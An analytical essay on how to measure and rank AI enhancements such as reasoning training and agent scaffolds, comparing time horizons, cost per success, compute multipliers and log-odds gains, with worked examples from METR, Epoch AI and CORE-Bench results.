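A 2026 analysis on Redwood Research's blog used METR's data on individual runs instead of the chart. It estimated each run's cost from its token count, then looked at successful runs on tasks close to each model's 50% time horizon. For current frontier models, these runs typically cost about 3% of what a person would charge, and this share had not risen as time horizons grew. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of 1 to 2 hours had a median cost of $1.29.

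Most of the difference between $1.29 and Ord's $240 comes from how METR draws the chart. According to its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gives each model one large budget. To find the horizon at a smaller budget, it counts every run that did not finish within that budget as a failure. A model's 50% horizon depends partly on its successes on much longer tasks, so the spending limit has to be high enough for those too. Dividing that limit by the horizon makes a 2-hour task look as expensive as a much longer one.

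Cutting runs off early also underestimates what agents could achieve with a smaller budget. Some agents submitted an answer only after a reminder that their tokens were running out, and with a smaller budget the reminder would have come sooner. As with the security tests, an agent that expects a large budget may also use its early tokens less efficiently.

Several short runs may also be better value than one long run. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark for making AI software run faster, compared the two at equal processor time. On tasks for single operators, the basic operations of a neural network, the best of four short runs scored 2.6% higher than one run four times as long. On larger parts of a system, the long run did better. A curve drawn only from long runs would therefore have missed the best result for the money on some tasks.

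An agent may also spend less than its budget. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research agents that each stopped after spending less than half of the money budgeted for tokens.

The 3% figure understates the price of finished work because it leaves out failures. At the 50% horizon, a buyer pays for one failure, on average, for every success. If a failure costs the same as a success, the total is 6% of the human cost, and if it costs five times as much, 18%. The successes may also be on the cheaper tasks of a given length. Even so, failures would have to cost about 30 times as much as successes before human work became cheaper, at least where recognising a failure costs little.

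Ord's figures are better evidence about costs near the limit of an agent's horizon, where much more spending achieves little, and poor evidence about what an ordinary task costs. Both sets of results fit a pattern that *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) describes, in which agents usually either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all.

### Human hours, wages and the value of the result

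Dollar equivalents let us compare tasks that share no other unit. A 1.5% speedup in the contest is worth about $3,750 of labour, and an answer to a GPQA question is worth $58 at the fee Erol and colleagues used. But each figure is only as accurate as the estimates of hours and wages behind it. The same speedup would be worth about $2,900 at the $119 an hour in *TasteVal*.

Errors in these estimates can affect the expenditure horizon far more than proportionally. METR recalculated its two longest horizons with different human costs:

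| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Reducing the human cost from $2,500 to $1,000 divides Opus 4.8's horizon by 27 and puts GPT-5.5 ahead. METR expects comparisons between models to hold despite errors in the human cost, and the ratio of the two horizons is similar in the lower two rows, at 1.4 and 1.5. A cost of $1,000 is below the $1,600 to $3,900 that the correction factor implies, so the ranking is unlikely to reverse here. But an enhancement's effect on the horizon could be much larger or smaller at $1,600 than at $2,500, so researchers should report the effect for several human costs or publish the whole spending curve.

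Replacement cost also assumes that the agent's work is as good as the work it replaces. If only the acceptable changes count, Opus 4.8's speedup falls to about 0.9%. People would charge $2,250 for that speedup, so Opus 4.8's horizon could be no higher than $2,250. The maintainer also thought the agents' changes, mostly adjustments to settings, would be less useful for training other models.

Even when an agent's work is as good as a person's, what people would charge for it does not measure its value. Cunningham and Shetty report that Muon cut the contest's training time by 21%. At $2,500 for each 1%, that is equivalent to about $50,000 of human work, but the figure would be the same if no one else had ever used Muon. Its value to the developers who trained large models with it depends on how much computing it saved them.

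The amount a company spends on agents also doesn't show what their work is worth. Cunningham shows that, at the most profitable budget, spending divided by value equals the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1%. If value rises by 0.1%, the work is worth ten times what the company pays for it.

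## Reasoning training: one enhancement in every unit

Most of the enhancements so far have figures in only one or two units, so it is hard to tell whether two results differ because of the unit or the enhancement. Reasoning training has published results that fit almost every unit. The first well-known example is OpenAI's o1, from 2024, which works through a problem at length before it answers. It likely started as GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained further on examples of step-by-step reasoning and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Epoch AI thinks the further training added less than 20% to the training compute.

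Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, is a less certain example. It may be the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. All these models are now old, but researchers have measured them in more ways than most newer ones.

### A compute multiplier of about 10

Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and test scores of one family of models, such as the GPT series. It then used the curve to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would need to match the reasoning model's score. Dividing that estimate by GPT-4o's training compute gave o1 a multiplier of about 9 on GPQA Diamond.

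If scores can range from 0% to 100%, the curve makes a score's log-odds rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds b to the log-odds, and reasoning training adds g, the multiplier is 10^(g/b). Based on Erol and colleagues' measurements, o1's gain on GPQA Diamond was 1.15 in log-odds. The multiplier would be 9 if the slope b were 1.2, and 84 if it were 0.6. The slope is estimated from a handful of models, so the multiplier is very uncertain.

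The division adds another error because it uses GPT-4o's real compute, but GPT-4o's score may not lie on the curve. If GPT-4o does better than the curve predicts for its compute, it would get a multiplier above 1 with no enhancement.

Epoch AI repeated the calculation on two mathematics tests, with other OpenAI reasoning models and with the Claude pair. The multipliers were between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of around 10. Neither test gave consistently higher multipliers. The GPT models gained more on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, than on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, while the Claude models gained more on the MATH problems.

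Epoch AI calls several parts of its own method "quite suspicious", including the pairing of models. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o, in which case o3's multiplier includes the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. The evidence for the Claude pair is mainly that Anthropic described 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded 3.5 Sonnet. A baseline can also already contain some of the enhancement, as happened when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its plain model V3 partly on the outputs of an early reasoning model.

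Longer outputs are another problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplies that by another 10 to 20. The multiplier therefore reflects both the training and the extra computation on each question. By comparing 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, Epoch AI attributed about half of the gain to training and half to extra computation. Because multipliers combine by multiplication, half of a tenfold gain is a factor of about 3.2. The split is similar on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Claude rose by 2.6 points from the October 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, and by another 3.0 with a 64,000-token thinking budget. The half attributed to training also includes some effect of longer outputs, because 3.7 Sonnet writes more than 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking.

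A third problem probably makes the multiplier too low. Developers improved their pretraining methods while they increased compute, so some of the gains along the curve came from better methods. This makes the curve too steep, so it underestimates the extra compute needed to reach o1's score.

### Gains in percentage points

Epoch AI also compared average scores with and without reasoning training on every benchmark for which it had suitable pairs. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks and rose by more than 5 points on most of the others. The tests with little gain include guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. But it also found clear gains on some tests of images and open-ended writing, so this explanation is incomplete. The share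 of tasks that don't improve may also be higher than 10% for work in general, because most benchmark questions have checkable answers.

Erol and colleagues ran GPT-4o and o1 on the same questions with the same prompt. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 47.1% to 73.8%, a gain of 26.8 points before rounding. On the 2024 AIME, it rose from 14.6% to 72.5%, a gain of 57.9 points. On the much easier GSM8K, it rose only from 92.0% to 94.0%.

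In log-odds, these gains are 1.15, 2.74 and 0.32. The AIME gain is 28 times the GSM8K gain in points but less than 9 times in log-odds, because GPT-4o had only 8 points left to gain on GSM8K.

For the Claude pair, the SWE-bench Verified results in SWE-agent plus tools show a gain of 14.2 points.

### A time horizon about four times as long

On METR's original suite of 170 tasks, Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% time horizon of 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o and 39.2 minutes for o1, which is 4.3 times as long.

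METR gives GPT-4o's horizon a 95% interval of 4.2 to 18.1 minutes, or about a factor of two either way, but gives no interval for o1. If o1's interval is proportionally as wide and the two errors are independent, the multiplier could be from 1.5 to 12. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the range is 2.1 to 8.9. Both ranges exclude 1, unlike the ranges for Claude Code and Codex.

Reasoning training may not account for all of the gain, because the scaffold changed too. GPT-4o ran in a simple loop that carries out one command at a time, while METR ran o1 in the more elaborate Triframe. Nobody has published o1's horizon in the simple loop, so we can't separate the two effects.

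The multiplier also depends on the tasks. On METR's later suite of 228 tasks, GPT-4o's horizon is about 6 minutes and o1's about 38, a multiplier of roughly 6. On SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues got 6.0 and 51.2 minutes, a multiplier of 8.6. The SWE-bench multiplier is probably too high, because the human times are estimates and those for easy problems are far too short. When Kwa and colleagues had people attempt four problems estimated to take about 4 minutes, the average time was 33 minutes. Such errors shorten the horizons of weak models the most, which inflates the multiplier between a weak model and a stronger one.

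The measured gain also depends on which curve is fitted to the data. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that assumes only that success never rises as tasks get longer. This curve predicted held-out results somewhat better than METR's S-shaped curve, and it puts o1's horizon at 7 times GPT-4o's.

The choice of curve matters more for Claude. METR's curve gives 29 minutes for the October 3.5 Sonnet and 59 for 3.7 Sonnet, a multiplier of 2.0. Gulyas's curve gives 45 and 58 minutes, a multiplier of only 1.3, but at the 80% success level it gives 2.4 and 21.7 minutes, a multiplier of 9. The curves disagree partly because 3.7 Sonnet's results do not follow an S-curve. According to *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, the model solved nearly 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours and none that take two to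 four. METR's curve must fall between those results, each of which is based on a small number of tasks. The safest reading is that 3.7 Sonnet became much more reliable on short tasks and that its gain on long ones is unclear.

A time horizon cannot express the GPQA gain reliably. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other benchmarks and found that the best models on GPQA Diamond do only slightly worse on questions that take people longer. On METR's own tasks, each doubling of task length raises the odds of failure by about 80%. If that held for GPQA, o1's gain would be worth 1.9 doublings of the time horizon, which would multiply it by 3.8. If each doubling of length raised the odds of failure by only 28%, the same gain would multiply the horizon by about 25. METR left out results where the relationship was weaker than that because it considers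 a horizon meaningless in those cases.

### The cost of an answer, with and without a human fallback

OpenAI charged six times as much per token for o1 as for GPT-4o, and o1 also produced more tokens. On the AIME, one attempt cost about 1 cent with GPT-4o and 52 cents with o1. The table gives the cost per success and the "cost with fallback", which is Erol and colleagues' frontier cost-of-pass and includes the option of paying a human expert. Both columns list GPT-4o's figure first.

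| Test | Expert's fee | Cost per success | Cost with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | $3.50 | 0.5 cents → 3 cents | $0.17 → $0.22 |
| MATH-500 | $12 | 1 cent → 15 cents | $0.96 → $0.90 |
| GPQA Diamond | $58 | 2 cents → 34 cents | $14.07 → $8.07 |
| AIME 2024 | $20 | 7 cents → 72 cents | $14.01 → $2.85 |

o1 raised the cost of a correct answer on all four tests without the fallback, about tenfold on the AIME, but cut the cost of an AIME problem by 80% with it.

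The difference comes almost entirely from problems that GPT-4o never solved in eight attempts. The AIME has 30 problems a year, and GPT-4o's $14.01 is consistent with sending 21 of them to the expert (21/30 × $20 = $14.00) and spending a cent on GPT-4o's own fees. For o1, about three problems went to the expert, which adds $2.00, and o1's fees add about 85 cents. Cost per success doesn't reflect that GPT-4o's cheap answers are all to the same few problems.

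On GSM8K, six of the 128 problems went to the expert when the model was GPT-4o, and six or seven when it was o1. The two extra points of accuracy came mostly from problems that GPT-4o solved on some attempts and not on others. Those points are worth very little here, because a second try with GPT-4o costs half a cent. The cost therefore rose by about the difference between the two models' fees. The pattern is similar but larger on MATH-500, where accuracy rose by 16 points but o1 saved only 6 cents.

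These figures depend heavily on the expert's fee. Erol and colleagues estimated that an expert would charge $9 to $20 for an AIME problem, and they used $20. With a $9 fee, the cost would fall from about $6.30 to $1.75, a saving of less than $5 instead of $11.

They also assume that the buyer can recognise a correct answer for free and knows in advance which problems the model will never solve. Suppose instead that the buyer tries the model once on every problem and sends each failure to the expert:

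- AIME with GPT-4o: $0.01 + 85.4% × $20 = $17.09
- AIME with o1: $0.52 + 27.5% × $20 = $6.02
- GSM8K with GPT-4o: $0.0045 + 8.0% × $3.50 = $0.28
- GSM8K with o1: $0.03 + 6.0% × $3.50 = $0.24

On GSM8K, o1 is instead the cheaper choice. A buyer who allows only one attempt benefits from a model that is right more consistently. But the difference is only 4 cents, and a gain of two points on 128 problems could be partly luck.

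The rise on GSM8K also reflects o1's price more than the effect of reasoning training. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model released two months later, lowered the cost with fallback to $0.11 on GSM8K and $2.03 on the AIME, below both GPT-4o and o1 on each test.

Erol and colleagues did not test Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If it cost the same per token as 3.5 Sonnet, its longer outputs alone would have made an answer two to three times as expensive without extended thinking, and 20 to 60 times as expensive with it.

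### The results and their baselines

| Measure | Baseline | With reasoning training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier, GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o, November 2024 version | o1 | about 9 |
| Compute multiplier, science and mathematics tests | GPT-4o, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | several OpenAI models, or Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 10, range 1 to 100 |
| Point gain, GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o, 47.1% | o1, 73.8% | 26.8 points |
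| Point gain, AIME 2024 | GPT-4o, 14.6% | o1, 72.5% | 57.9 points |
| Point gain, SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 49.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 63.2% | 14.2 points |
| Time-horizon multiplier, METR's 170 tasks | GPT-4o in a simple loop, 9.2 minutes | o1 in Triframe, 39.2 minutes | 4.3, range about 2 to 9 |
| Time-horizon multiplier, METR's 170 tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October), 29 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 minutes | 2.0 |
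| Cost per success, AIME 2024 | GPT-4o, 7 cents | o1, 72 cents | about 10 times as expensive |
| Cost with fallback, AIME 2024 | GPT-4o or an expert at $20, $14.01 | o1 or the same expert, $2.85 | 80% cheaper |
| Cost with fallback, GSM8K | GPT-4o or an expert at $3.50, $0.17 | o1 or the same expert, $0.22 | about 30% more expensive |

"GPT-4o" refers to different versions in different rows. Epoch AI used the November 2024 version, while Erol and colleagues list the May 2024 release. Epoch AI notes that the May and August versions scored differently from the November one, with about 49% on both GPQA Diamond and the hardest MATH problems. The reasoning setting of o1 may also differ between rows.

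### Why "one model generation" is circular

The table has no row for model generations because the later model in that calculation would be the enhanced model itself. OpenAI presented o1 as the start of a new series because of its reasoning training, so the numerator and denominator are the same number. The result is one generation on both the AIME, where o1 gained 58 points, and GSM8K, where it gained 2.

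Using an even later model for comparison does not solve this, because that model has had reasoning training too. On METR's original suite, o3 has a horizon of 94 minutes. Measured in doublings of the horizon, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 is 63% of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. This percentage is the share of the progress from GPT-4o to o3 that had arrived with o1, and it would be below 100% for any enhancement that developers kept and built on.

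Comparing the step to o1 with an earlier step avoids this circularity. The horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o, a factor of 1.7. Measured in doublings, the step to o1 was 2.7 times as large. But the 2.7 is very rough, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o were 14 months apart and differed in many ways, and both horizons are uncertain by a factor of two.

GPT-4.5 is probably the best yardstick, because OpenAI made it mainly by scaling up pretraining, without the reasoning training that produced o1. METR found that GPT-4.5's horizon was longer than GPT-4o's but shorter than those of o1 and the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the 29-minute horizon that Kwa and colleagues give for that Claude model also applies here, GPT-4.5 was at most 1.7 doublings ahead of GPT-4o, and o1 was 2.1 ahead. On METR's tasks, reasoning training was therefore worth at least 1.2 generations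 of pretraining.

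## How the measures rank the same enhancements

Reasoning training made o1's time horizon about four times as long as GPT-4o's, but it also made a correct answer on the AIME about ten times as expensive. Someone choosing between several enhancements needs to rank them, and the best by one measure can be the worst by another, except under certain conditions.

### When the orders must agree

Suppose a model's results depend on a single underlying ability, C, and an enhancement works by raising it. The equations that Ho and colleagues fitted connect such an ability to four of the measures. If an enhancement raises C by g, then:

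- the benchmark score becomes σ(α(C + g − D))
- the gain equals g/1.05 model generations, counting the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as one
- the time horizon grows by a factor of e^(3.69g)
- the compute-equivalent gain is e^(g/k), where k is about 0.17

All four measures rise with g, so they rank any set of enhancements in the same order, but the gaps between enhancements differ from measure to measure. The table assumes a baseline score of 50% and a slope, α, of 1.

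| Rise in ability | Point gain | Generations | Time-horizon multiplier | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.19 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 9.9 | 0.38 | 4.4 | 10.8 |

The measures agree only if every enhancement is tested on the same tasks, because α and D differ between tests. The enhancements must also share a baseline, because every gain is measured against one. The agreement also holds only if cost is ignored, since none of the formulas include it.

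The compute multiplier also needs a single family of models. Ho and colleagues got a k of 0.12 from the LLaMA 3.1 models and 0.20 from LLaMA 2. A rise of 0.2 in ability would be a multiplier of 5.3 when measured against LLaMA 3.1, while a larger rise of 0.3 would be a multiplier of only 4.5 when measured against LLaMA 2.

Published results often don't meet these conditions. Kapoor and colleagues looked for earlier tests of the models on their leaderboard and found only two benchmarks on which anyone had run four or more of those models in the same scaffold.

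Describing a model by a single ability is also only an approximation. METR suggests that an overall success rate might be enough to describe an agent if every task were equally valuable, or if the order of difficulty were the same for every agent. Real agents come fairly close to the second condition. Ho and colleagues' combined index predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85. Single benchmarks did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 with enough data, and SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons worse than guessing the average would have. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis that found a second dimension in benchmark results, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. An enhancement that mainly moved a model along that dimension would rank high or low depending on the test.

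### Same order, different sizes

When the conditions do hold, a time horizon may add little to a plain score. *How to game the METR plot* recovered METR's exponential trend from overall accuracy alone, by assuming the same slope for every model. A commenter on that post pointed out that the two measures look very different. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75%, GPT-5 about 70% and o3 about 66%, but Opus 4.5's horizon was roughly twice GPT-5's and three times o3's.

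*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers often choose a metric because it ranks models accurately, whether or not the gaps between scores mean anything. It gives the example of two hypothetical software engineers who use coding agents. One has to check the agent's work every few hours and wants the highest success rate within that interval. The other wants the agent to handle the longest task it can at a tolerable error rate. Success rate can't exceed 100%, but task length has no upper limit.

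As the baseline horizon grows, an enhancement that doubles it can therefore lose nearly all its value for one engineer and none for the other. Suppose the first engineer checks the work every hour, so each task takes one hour, and each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.7. If the baseline horizon is one hour, doubling it raises success on these tasks from 50% to 67%. If it is already 16 hours, doubling it raises success from 94% to 97%.

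Doubling the horizon may not double the value, even for the second engineer. A METR researcher replied to the same post that they would not be surprised if doubling the horizon sped up work on very long tasks by a factor of only about 1.2. People would have to step in half as often, but each time they would face more code that they understood less well.

### An invented example

The following three enhancements are invented. They all start from the same agent, which costs $1 per attempt and has this chance of success:

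success = 1/(1 + exp(−0.7 × log₂(horizon/task length)))

This is the S-shaped curve that METR uses and describes in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), with a slope of about 1 in METR's units.

- X doubles the horizon and raises the cost of an attempt to $1.50. Its developers test it on tasks exactly as long as the baseline horizon.
- Y quadruples the horizon and raises the cost to $2. Its developers test it on tasks 16 times as long.
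- Z leaves the success rate unchanged and cuts the cost to 50 cents. Its developers use the same tasks as X's.

On X's tasks, log₂(horizon/task length) rises from 0 to 1, which raises the success rate from 50% to 1/(1 + e^(−0.7)), or 66.8%. On Y's tasks, it rises from −4 to −2, which raises the success rate from 5.7% to 19.8%.

| Enhancement | Success | Point gain | Time-horizon multiplier | Cost per success | Change in cost |
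|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% → 66.8% | 16.8 | 2 | $2.00 → $2.24 | 12% more |
| Y | 5.7% → 19.8% | 14.0 | 4 | $17.44 → $10.11 | 42% less |
| Z | 50% → 50% | 0 | 1 | $2.00 → $1.00 | 50% less |

The order is X, Y, Z by points and Y, X, Z by time horizon. It is Z, Y, X by percentage saved per success, the reverse of the order by points. Dollars saved per success give a fourth order, Y, Z, X, because Y saves $7.33 and Z saves $1.

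Y falls behind X in points only because its developers chose harder tasks. If all three developers used the same tasks, the results would be:

| Enhancement | Short tasks: point gain | Short tasks: cost per success | Long tasks: point gain | Long tasks: cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 16.8 | $2.24 | 5.2 | $13.75 |
| Y | 30.2 | $2.49 | 14.0 | $10.11 |
| Z | 0 | $1.00 | 0 | $8.72 |

Y now leads in points at both lengths, as it does in time horizon. Cost per success still gives a different order, which changes with task length. A success costs less with X than with Y on the short tasks, about the same on tasks twice as long as the baseline horizon, and more on the long tasks. Y doubles the price of an attempt, so it lowers the cost of a success only where it more than doubles the success rate. It multiplies the rate by 1.6 on the short tasks and by 3.5 on the long ones.

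Log-odds and generation equivalents would both have avoided the reversal between X and Y, even on separate tests. In log-odds, X gains 0.7 and Y gains 1.4. If the next model tripled the baseline horizon, it would gain 25.2 points on X's tasks and 9.8 on Y's, so X would be worth 0.67 generations and Y 1.4. Generation equivalents largely correct for a test's difficulty because they divide the enhancement's gain by the later model's gain on the same test.

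### Four causes of reversal

The example contains three causes of reversal: task difficulty, cost and, in a sense, an uneven effect, since Y's saving depends on the length of the tasks. The remaining cause is the baseline, which was the same for all three. Each has a real counterpart:

- *Task difficulty:* reasoning training added 58 points on the AIME but only 2 on GSM8K, where GPT-4o already scored 92%.
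- *Baseline:* on CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Code's lead with Opus 4.5 was 36 points over CORE-Agent but 44 over the generalist scaffold, going by the results listed under *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.
- *Cost:* with Opus 4.1, switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code lost 9 points but made each solved task about 3% cheaper, according to the figures in *CORE-Bench Hard*.
- *Uneven effect across tasks:* Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 greatly on CORE-Bench and not measurably on METR's tasks.

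Z also has a close counterpart in *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project to collect evaluation results in one format. It compares two scaffolds, Codex and OpenClaw, running GPT-5.4. They reached the same accuracy, but Codex was cheaper and faster. Switching from OpenClaw to Codex therefore adds no accuracy points but saves money.

Cost per success can also mislead when the money buys something that the measure leaves out. *KernelGenBench* (2026) tests agents on writing kernels, the small programs that carry out basic operations on AI chips. Specialised agents used 4.99 million tokens per successful kernel on average, compared with 1.45 to 3.33 million for Claude Code. Part of the difference arose because the specialised agents kept working to make kernels faster after they were correct. Cost per success includes those extra tokens but not the added speed, which might be worth the money to a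 company that runs the kernel millions of times.

If each of these enhancements simply let the agent reach every score at a fixed fraction of the old cost, accounting for cost would not reverse their ranking, and a single efficiency figure would be enough. METR doubts that newer models improve in this way. It cites a study in which the gains between generations came mainly from solving more kinds of task, and solving them more reliably, rather than from using fewer tokens.

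An enhancement's effect can also vary across models, so two teams may rank the same scaffolds differently because they use different models. Gundlach and colleagues measured this interaction between model and scaffold by checking whether models keep their order when the scaffold changes. On GAIA, any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their relative order when both moved from the generalist scaffold to Open Deep Research. On CORE-Bench Hard, the models' rankings in CORE-Agent and Claude Code were negatively correlated.

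### Why Claude Code helped on one test and not the other

The two tests of Claude Code with Opus 4.5 differ in their baselines. The HAL team built its baseline, CORE-Agent, to compare models fairly by running any model in the same scaffold. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team had assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely connected, but the Claude Code result made it doubt this. METR's baseline was better suited to the model, which left less for Claude Code to improve. Before the main test, METR tries a new model on a small development set of tasks, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures.

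The tasks also differ. CORE-Bench Hard requires the agent to install and run a paper's code, and it excludes code that took more than 45 minutes to run. METR's tasks are more varied, and some would take a person all day. A scaffold that is especially good at getting unfamiliar code to run could raise scores a lot on CORE-Bench but only a little on METR's tasks.

CORE-Bench also had grading errors. The best agents scored around 20% when the team built the test, and many of the errors became apparent only with much stronger agents.

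The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. If the curve from the invented example also applied to CORE-Bench, the rise from 42% to 78% would correspond to a time-horizon multiplier of 4.7, which METR's test should have detected. On the corrected version of CORE-Bench, the rise from 82.1% to 89.7% would correspond to a multiplier of only 1.9, which METR's test could easily have missed. The corrected lead is only three tasks, so the scaffold may have a modest effect on both tests or no effect on either.

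### Choosing a unit for the question

For forecasting, the time-horizon multiplier has the advantage of converting into months of progress. But enhancements with different effects can convert into the same number of months. If horizons double every 3.6 months, X is worth 3.6 months. If prices fall tenfold a year, they halve in about 3.6 months, so Z is also worth 3.6 months. X lets agents do longer tasks sooner, while Z only makes the same tasks cheaper sooner.

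Safety testers usually care whether a system can do a particular dangerous thing. Fogelson and colleagues argue that for some abilities, such as reliably helping a user reproduce a software vulnerability, most of the harm may come once a model crosses a fixed threshold. For these abilities, the success rate on the task is more informative than a multiplier. Other dangers, such as the number of targets an attacker can reach, have no threshold, and speed and cost also matter.

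Buyers need the cost per success on their own work, including the cost of mistakes. Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing the scaffold people will actually use to measure typical performance, and trying several scaffolds and taking the best result to measure maximum ability. By that rule, a buyer and a safety tester should report different figures for the same model.

Researchers comparing methods want to know which is better, regardless of the money spent or the difficulty of the test. Log-odds gains on the same tasks, at the same token budget, come closest to measuring this. The baseline should include simple methods such as retrying, which matched far more elaborate agents on HumanEval.

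| Question | Best unit | How to test | Unit most likely to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting: how much sooner will an ability arrive? | Time-horizon multiplier, converted to months at a stated pace | The tasks and token budget behind the trend | Points, which shrink as scores near 100% |
| Safety testing: can the system do this dangerous task? | Success rate on that task, with the cost of repeated attempts | Several scaffolds and large budgets, keeping the best result | Cost per success alone, which is lowest at small budgets |
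| Purchasing: which system should do this work? | Cost per success, plus the cost of mistakes | The buyer's own tasks and scaffold | Time-horizon multiplier, which leaves out price |
| Comparing research ideas: which method is better? | Log-odds gain at equal token use | One model, one set of tasks and a well-tuned simple baseline | Compute multipliers from different model families |

A reader can't interpret a figure in any unit without knowing the baseline's exact model version, scaffold and reasoning setting. The HAL team complains that most published evaluations don't name the scaffold. A report of a gain should also list the tasks, how long they take people and any changes to the grading. For costs, it should state the token budget, the date of the prices and whether the total includes failed attempts.

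The number of runs matters too. Almost every entry on the CORE-Bench Hard leaderboard comes from a single run, so the leaderboard doesn't show how much most scores vary by chance. The report should also give an interval for the gain itself.

A horizon should also be reported with the version of the analysis that produced it. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. Dividing an enhanced agent's horizon calculated after the correction by its baseline's horizon calculated before it could hide a real gain of that size.

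The most useful disclosure is the outcome and cost of every attempt, in a shared format like the one *Every Eval Ever* proposes. Anyone can use those records to calculate the point gain, the log-odds gain and the cost per success, as well as the time horizon if they also know how long the tasks take humans.
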